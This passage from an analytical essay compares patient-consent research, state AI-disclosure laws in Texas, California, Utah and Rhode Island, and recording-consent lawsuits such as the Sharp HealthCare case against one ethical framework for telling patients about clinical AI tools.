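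The experiment suggests that disclosure does little harm, at least for messages. It also slightly weakens Hatherley's claim that nobody had observed aversion toward clinicians who use AI, although the label described the AI as the author, not an adviser. Respondents rated unlabeled replies about the same as those with a human label, perhaps because they assumed a person had written them. If so, a hospital that says nothing leaves patients with a false belief, which helps Rodriguez's case. Cavalier and colleagues still favor disclosure because they think patients have a right to know where their information comes from. In a follow-up survey, the most popular of five disclosures said the doctor wrote the message "with the support of automated tools". That wording is reassuring but somewhat misleading if the AI wrote the draft.

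Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, studied consent to ambient scribes at NYU Langone Health in New York. They observed and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who had experience with the tools. When given a brief description, 81.6% of the patients consented, compared with 55.3% when given details about the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

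That is a large drop, but the study was not randomized, and its authors say it cannot show causation. Both percentages are of the same 103 patients, so the longer version may have raised doubts partly because patients could compare the two. In ordinary practice, refusals can be very rare. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation from Kaiser Permanente in California in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after a standard notice, such as a sign or a spoken explanation. A low refusal rate may mean that patients are content or that they have been told little.

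The patients worried mostly about privacy. About 41% said they would censor themselves when discussing sexual health with a scribe running, and 35% when discussing mental health. Nearly all thought it important to know where the audio went and who could hear it. Mello's first question covers only physical harm, and none of her six items concerns data, so a hospital that followed them literally could omit what these patients most wanted to know. Patients who censor themselves could also be at physical risk if they leave out a symptom.

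Clinicians had different objections. Some had no time for the conversation, and one said that merely asking aroused suspicion. Another doubted that patients felt free to refuse: "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit and confirming their permission at the start of it, which should ease the time pressure and the awkwardness.

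Ulizio and colleagues found a similar split in their focus groups at the Texas Medical Center, a large cluster of hospitals in Houston. They held three online groups in May and June 2025 with 19 participants, two of them patient advocates. Advocates and ethicists tended to want notification, especially when AI contributes to diagnoses, treatment plans or messages to patients. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients, and one provider expected to spend most of a visit explaining AI. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. Another provider couldn't think of a way to turn some models off, and wondered whether a patient who objected would have to go without care. Some participants therefore proposed telling patients without letting them opt out, much as Rodriguez does. The study had too few participants to show how common each view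 is.

More research could settle some of these disputes. A hospital could randomly vary its notice about a sepsis alert and measure whether families call a nurse sooner, which would help answer Mello's second question for that tool. Researchers could also time the conversations that physicians dread, or check whether hospitals that disclose their tools test them less carefully. Hatherley's warning implies that they do, but he presents no data on that point.

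Research would not settle other disagreements. If the notice never led families to call sooner, Rodriguez could still say that they deserved to know, and Mello that it had not helped them. Researchers could estimate the cost of treating patients who refuse AI for political reasons, but that estimate would not show whether other patients should share the cost.

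## How state disclosure laws compare with the framework

Texas, California, Utah and Rhode Island now require health care providers to tell patients about some uses of AI. A hospital covered by one of these laws must obey it, whatever the hospital concludes from Mello's two questions about physical harm and patient agency. The laws are short, but they cover quite different things.

### Texas: diagnosis, and perhaps everything else

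Texas has two overlapping laws. The narrower one, *S.B. No. 1188*, took effect on September 1, 2025. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients. Those purposes include recommending a diagnosis or course of treatment based on the patient's medical record. Practitioners must also review any records the AI creates. The duty to disclose falls on the individual practitioner. The law sets no deadline or form for disclosure and makes no exception, even for emergencies. Penalties run up to $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one, and licensing agencies can discipline a provider after three violations.

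SB 1188 does not define artificial intelligence, which again raises the question of the ECG machine, whose automatic reading is plainly diagnostic. Legislators probably did not intend to make doctors disclose it, but the text does not rule that out.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, is broader. Its health care clause, in the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*, applies whenever an AI system "is used in relation to health care service or treatment". The provider must inform the patient or her representative no later than the day the service or treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, and it must avoid "dark patterns", designs that undermine a person's ability to choose. A hyperlink to a web page is enough. The clause has no exception for output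 that a clinician has reviewed.

What the provider must disclose is less clear. The health care clause requires the same disclosure as a clause about government agencies, which must tell consumers that they are *interacting* with an AI system. But a patient does not interact with a sepsis alert in the ordinary sense. The law firm AGG writes in *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* that the Act may affect virtually any AI system used in connection with care. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, an article for the Texas Medical Association, writes that the duty arises when the patient "interacts with" AI. AGG's broad reading better fits the condition that triggers the duty, though the message the provider has to give supports Pierce's narrower one.

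A cautious hospital will follow the broad reading, since a web page costs little and the penalty for a violation that the provider cannot cure is $80,000 to $200,000. Only the attorney general, not patients, can sue under the Act, and he must first give the provider 60 days to cure the violation. Licensing agencies can add sanctions if he recommends them.

The notices Texas patients read may be quite vague. *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules*, published by TMLT, a malpractice insurer for Texas doctors, offers sample notices. The one for imaging says that the patient's radiologist "may use" AI software as a supportive tool and remains responsible for reading the images, and it lists whom to contact with questions. A patient can't tell from this whether AI read her own scan. The phrase "may use" also may not satisfy SB 1188, which requires practitioners to disclose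 their use of the technology. The sample for an ambient scribe goes further than either law requires, asking the patient to opt in and to renew her consent every year.

### California: messages that no clinician has reviewed

California's main disclosure law concerns what patients hear or read. It applies when a health facility, clinic or physician's office uses generative AI to produce written or verbal communications about a patient's clinical information. The text in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, requires a disclaimer that AI generated the communication, along with clear instructions for reaching a human. The place of the disclaimer depends on the medium:

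- at the beginning of a letter or email;
- throughout an online chat or a video;
- aloud at the start and end of an audio message.

AB 3030 exempts messages about scheduling, billing and other clerical matters, as well as any communication that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed". The second exemption removes most of the overlap with Mello's article, which covers only tools with human oversight.

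The exemption gives hospitals a good reason to have clinicians check what AI writes. But a state inspector can more easily find out whether a clinician opened a draft than whether she read it carefully, and even a careful reader can miss a mistake. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) quotes a legislator's account of a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they used a systematically biased model. That study was about diagnosis, so it is limited evidence of how well doctors proofread messages. Still, it suggests that human review is a weak reason to assume patients have nothing to learn from disclosure.

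Beyond what AB 3030 requires, California's Medical Practice Act does not require physicians to tell patients specifically that they use AI, according to the Medical Board. The state's 2026 legislation on AI in health care mostly did not address what patients are told. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* describes two laws on AI decision support that take effect on January 1, 2027. AB 1979 requires facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers keep their independent professional judgment when using these systems. SB 503 requires developers and providers to look for and reduce biased effects on patients with legally protected characteristics. The governor vetoed another bill, AB 2575.

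Neither new law appears to require a hospital to tell patients about these systems. SB 503 may still lead to better notices, because developers will have to give hospitals documents on how they evaluated a system, its limitations and the kinds of data they trained it on. Reed Smith's lawyers note that developers have generally been unwilling to provide this information. Hospitals need much of it for the disclosures that Mello recommends.

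AB 1979 might also stop California facilities from copying Utah's prescription pilot. The July version that the Medical Board analyzed barred facilities from using AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Asking the patient's permission would not be enough for a hospital to use such a tool.

### Utah and Rhode Island: conversations and visit notes

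Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 at first required doctors and other licensed professionals to disclose prominently when a person was interacting with generative AI as part of their services. A 2025 amendment, Senate Bill 226, narrowed this to "high-risk" interactions, such as when the AI collects health data and gives medical advice the patient might rely on. The professional must disclose the AI at the start, aloud if the conversation is spoken and in writing if it is written. An AI system that clearly identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the interaction can protect the provider from enforcement.

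The Utah law covers conversations, so it does not apply to software that works in the background. A patient chatting with a symptom checker must be told that it is AI, but her hospital could run a sepsis alert on her record without telling her. The law addresses one fairly specific wrong, which is letting people believe they are talking to a human.

Rhode Island's law is narrower still and easier to understand. Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes the full 43-word duty. Providers and facilities that use AI to document in-person or telehealth visits must tell patients they do so and review the documentation for accuracy after the visit. The duty does not cover other uses of AI, such as reading X-rays. The law does not prescribe wording for the notice, and the quoted duty contains no deadline or exception.

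The review requirement was a late addition. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), the House bill as introduced in February, required only notice and named no penalty. The bill was to take effect on passage. FastDemocracy's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act* (2026), which tracks the Senate version, records the governor's signature on June 22, but Data Protection Report gives the effective date as June 16.

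California doesn't require providers to disclose AI use if a clinician has reviewed the output, while Rhode Island requires both review and disclosure. Rhode Island's approach makes more sense for visit notes, because the patient was present and may remember something the clinician has forgotten. The patient is more likely to check the note if she knows that software drafted it.

Rhode Island requires more than notice in psychotherapy. Nixon Peabody, a law firm, reports that a separate act signed the same month requires a therapist to explain in writing certain uses of AI and to obtain written consent if she records or transcribes the session. Privacy explains the stricter rule for therapy better than Mello's first question does, since a transcript of therapy is no more likely to cause physical injury than a transcript of a checkup. The NYU Langone patients who said they would censor themselves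 about mental health would probably welcome the rule.

### Recording laws and the Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

An ambient scribe has to record, or at least listen to, the conversation, so recording laws much older than the AI statutes also apply. California requires every party to a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. Texas and Rhode Island generally allow a recording if one participant consents, and that can be the doctor. These laws apply whether or not AI is involved, and complying with an AI statute does not satisfy them. In California, a hospital may owe a patient no disclaimer for a scribe's note under AB 3030 and still break the law by recording her without her consent.

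Jose Saucedo's proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego concerns this kind of recording. De Marco (2025) reported the allegations for the public broadcaster KPBS in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. According to the complaint, Sharp began using a scribe from the company Abridge in April 2025, and Saucedo discovered that it had recorded his July appointment only when he read his medical notes. The suit alleges that the tool added statements to patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened. When Saucedo complained, the clinic allegedly apologized and told him the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

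According to an estimate in the suit, Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The suit seeks damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. The complaint cites a state law allowing $5,000 per violation, according to a news report on ArcaMax, so the sums could be very large. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation, and no court has found the allegations true.

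The Sharp suit was still open when EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* covered a similar suit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare, which three patients filed in April 2026 (*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2026). In May, Farley and Saladrigas (2026) listed the Sharp suit in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* without mentioning a ruling. No decision appears to have been reported since, but the suit's current status is unconfirmed.

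Courts have reached different results in early lawsuits over AI tools that analyze phone calls. Farley and Saladrigas describe a suit against the vendor Invoca that a federal court in California allowed to proceed in November 2025, partly because Invoca could use the recorded data for its own purposes. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim about calls to dental clinics, holding that listening and transcribing were part of the phone company's ordinary business, which the federal wiretapping law exempts. The plaintiff had made no claim under a state recording law. Neither case involved an exam room, but the California ruling suggests that hospitals should ask what an AI scribe's vendor may do with the audio.

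Patients elsewhere are now bringing similar claims. O’Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office*, reported a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law in November. Van Alstin, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, describes a suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over the alleged use of recordings to improve Abridge's products. A notice to parents that software will write up the visit would answer only part of that complaint, because it would not cover what else the company might do with the recording.

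A hospital could have avoided the main claim in the Sharp suit by asking patients for consent. Mello's framework also seems to call for asking when patients can easily refuse a tool. EMARKETER notes that Abridge, the vendor, has scripts on its website that clinicians can use to obtain consent. If the allegations are true, Sharp did not ask its patients.

### Four tools compared

The table applies the laws to four tools, assuming that a clinician reviews each tool's output. The last column is an inference from Mello's two questions. Some Texas entries depend on how broadly the Governance Act applies.

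| Tool | Texas | California | Rhode Island | Mello's two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | Notice on the broad reading of the Governance Act; SB 1188 applies only if the tool also suggests a diagnosis or treatment | No AB 3030 disclaimer for a reviewed note, but permission to record | Notice, plus review for accuracy | Usually low harm, high agency: ask |
| Sepsis alert | Probably notice under SB 1188 when staff use the alert; notice on the broad reading of the Governance Act | No specific notice | No specific notice | Grave harm, little agency: tell if the notice is specific enough to use, otherwise neither |
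| AI-drafted message that a clinician reviewed | Notice on the broad reading of the Governance Act; SB 1188 may apply if AI recommends a diagnosis or treatment | Exempt from AB 3030 | No specific notice | Harm varies, some agency: probably tell when the message gives medical advice |
| AI-read scan that a radiologist reviewed | Notice under SB 1188; also on the broad reading of the Governance Act | No specific notice; exempt if AI wrote the report and a clinician reviewed it | No specific notice | Potentially serious harm, some agency: tell, or ask if the patient can decline the AI |

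The state laws and the framework differ most on the sepsis alert. It stands out as dangerous under Mello's first question, but California and Rhode Island require no specific notice of it. Even SB 1188 may not apply, because Mr. Park's nurse received no alert and it is debatable whether she "used" AI to diagnose him. The broad reading of the Governance Act avoids this problem because disclosure depends only on whether the hospital used AI in relation to his care.

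Rhode Island requires notice of an AI scribe but not of a program that looks for tumors. That seems odd if disclosure should depend on the risk of harm, but more sensible if it should depend on patients' agency, because a scribe is easy to refuse. Mello's framework would probably favor telling patients about the tumor program as well.

Whether a state law requires disclosure generally depends on facts a hospital can identify without estimating risk, such as what staff use the tool for, whether a patient converses with it, or whether a clinician has reviewed the output. Mello's questions about harm and agency relate more closely to the reasons for telling patients, but they are much harder to answer, and the hospital has a stake in the answers.

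### One rule for all tools, or a judgment about each

The best argument for a uniform rule is that hospitals should not judge their own tools. A hospital that has paid for a sepsis program may be too ready to believe that nurses will catch the program's errors. It can also make a tool hard to refuse and then conclude that telling patients is pointless, as Ploug and Holm might fear. A rule like Rhode Island's leaves hospitals little discretion. The state can check whether the patient received a notice, and doctors can follow the rule without a committee or a lawyer.

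How simple a rule is depends partly on how it is written, however. Texas's rule is broad, but lawyers and doctors still describe its scope differently. States can also supervise judgments about risk. After a complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand a tool's performance metrics, its known limitations and a description of how the provider monitors it, according to the Texas Legislature. Similar powers would let a regulator check a hospital's answer to Mello's first question, though that would take more expertise than checking whether a web page exists.

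The case against a uniform rule is that it produces notices patients cannot use. Under the broad reading of the Governance Act, a Texas hospital might link to a page listing forty AI tools, and a patient who opened it would not know which ones mattered to her. The notice could comply with the Act and still not help Mr. Park's family. Mello and her co-authors warn that separate notices about every tool might overwhelm patients.

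This is a serious objection to relying on uniform notices alone, but a weaker one to requiring them as a minimum. A general notice at admission at least lets patients know they can ask. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Testimony on 26-S 2570* (2026) supported the state's notice requirement as a safeguard against improper use of AI, while accepting that the technology could improve care and reduce costs. A legislature could require a short general notice and let hospitals decide for each tool which patients need to be told more.

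Hospitals can already use Mello's framework alongside state disclosure laws. In Texas, a hospital that thinks disclosing its sepsis alert is pointless must still give any notice the law requires. It can then use Mello's questions to decide whether to tell a family like Mr. Park's what symptoms to watch for. In California, no AI disclosure statute requires a specific notice of that alert, but a hospital there may still have an ethical reason to give one, and the common law of informed consent still applies.
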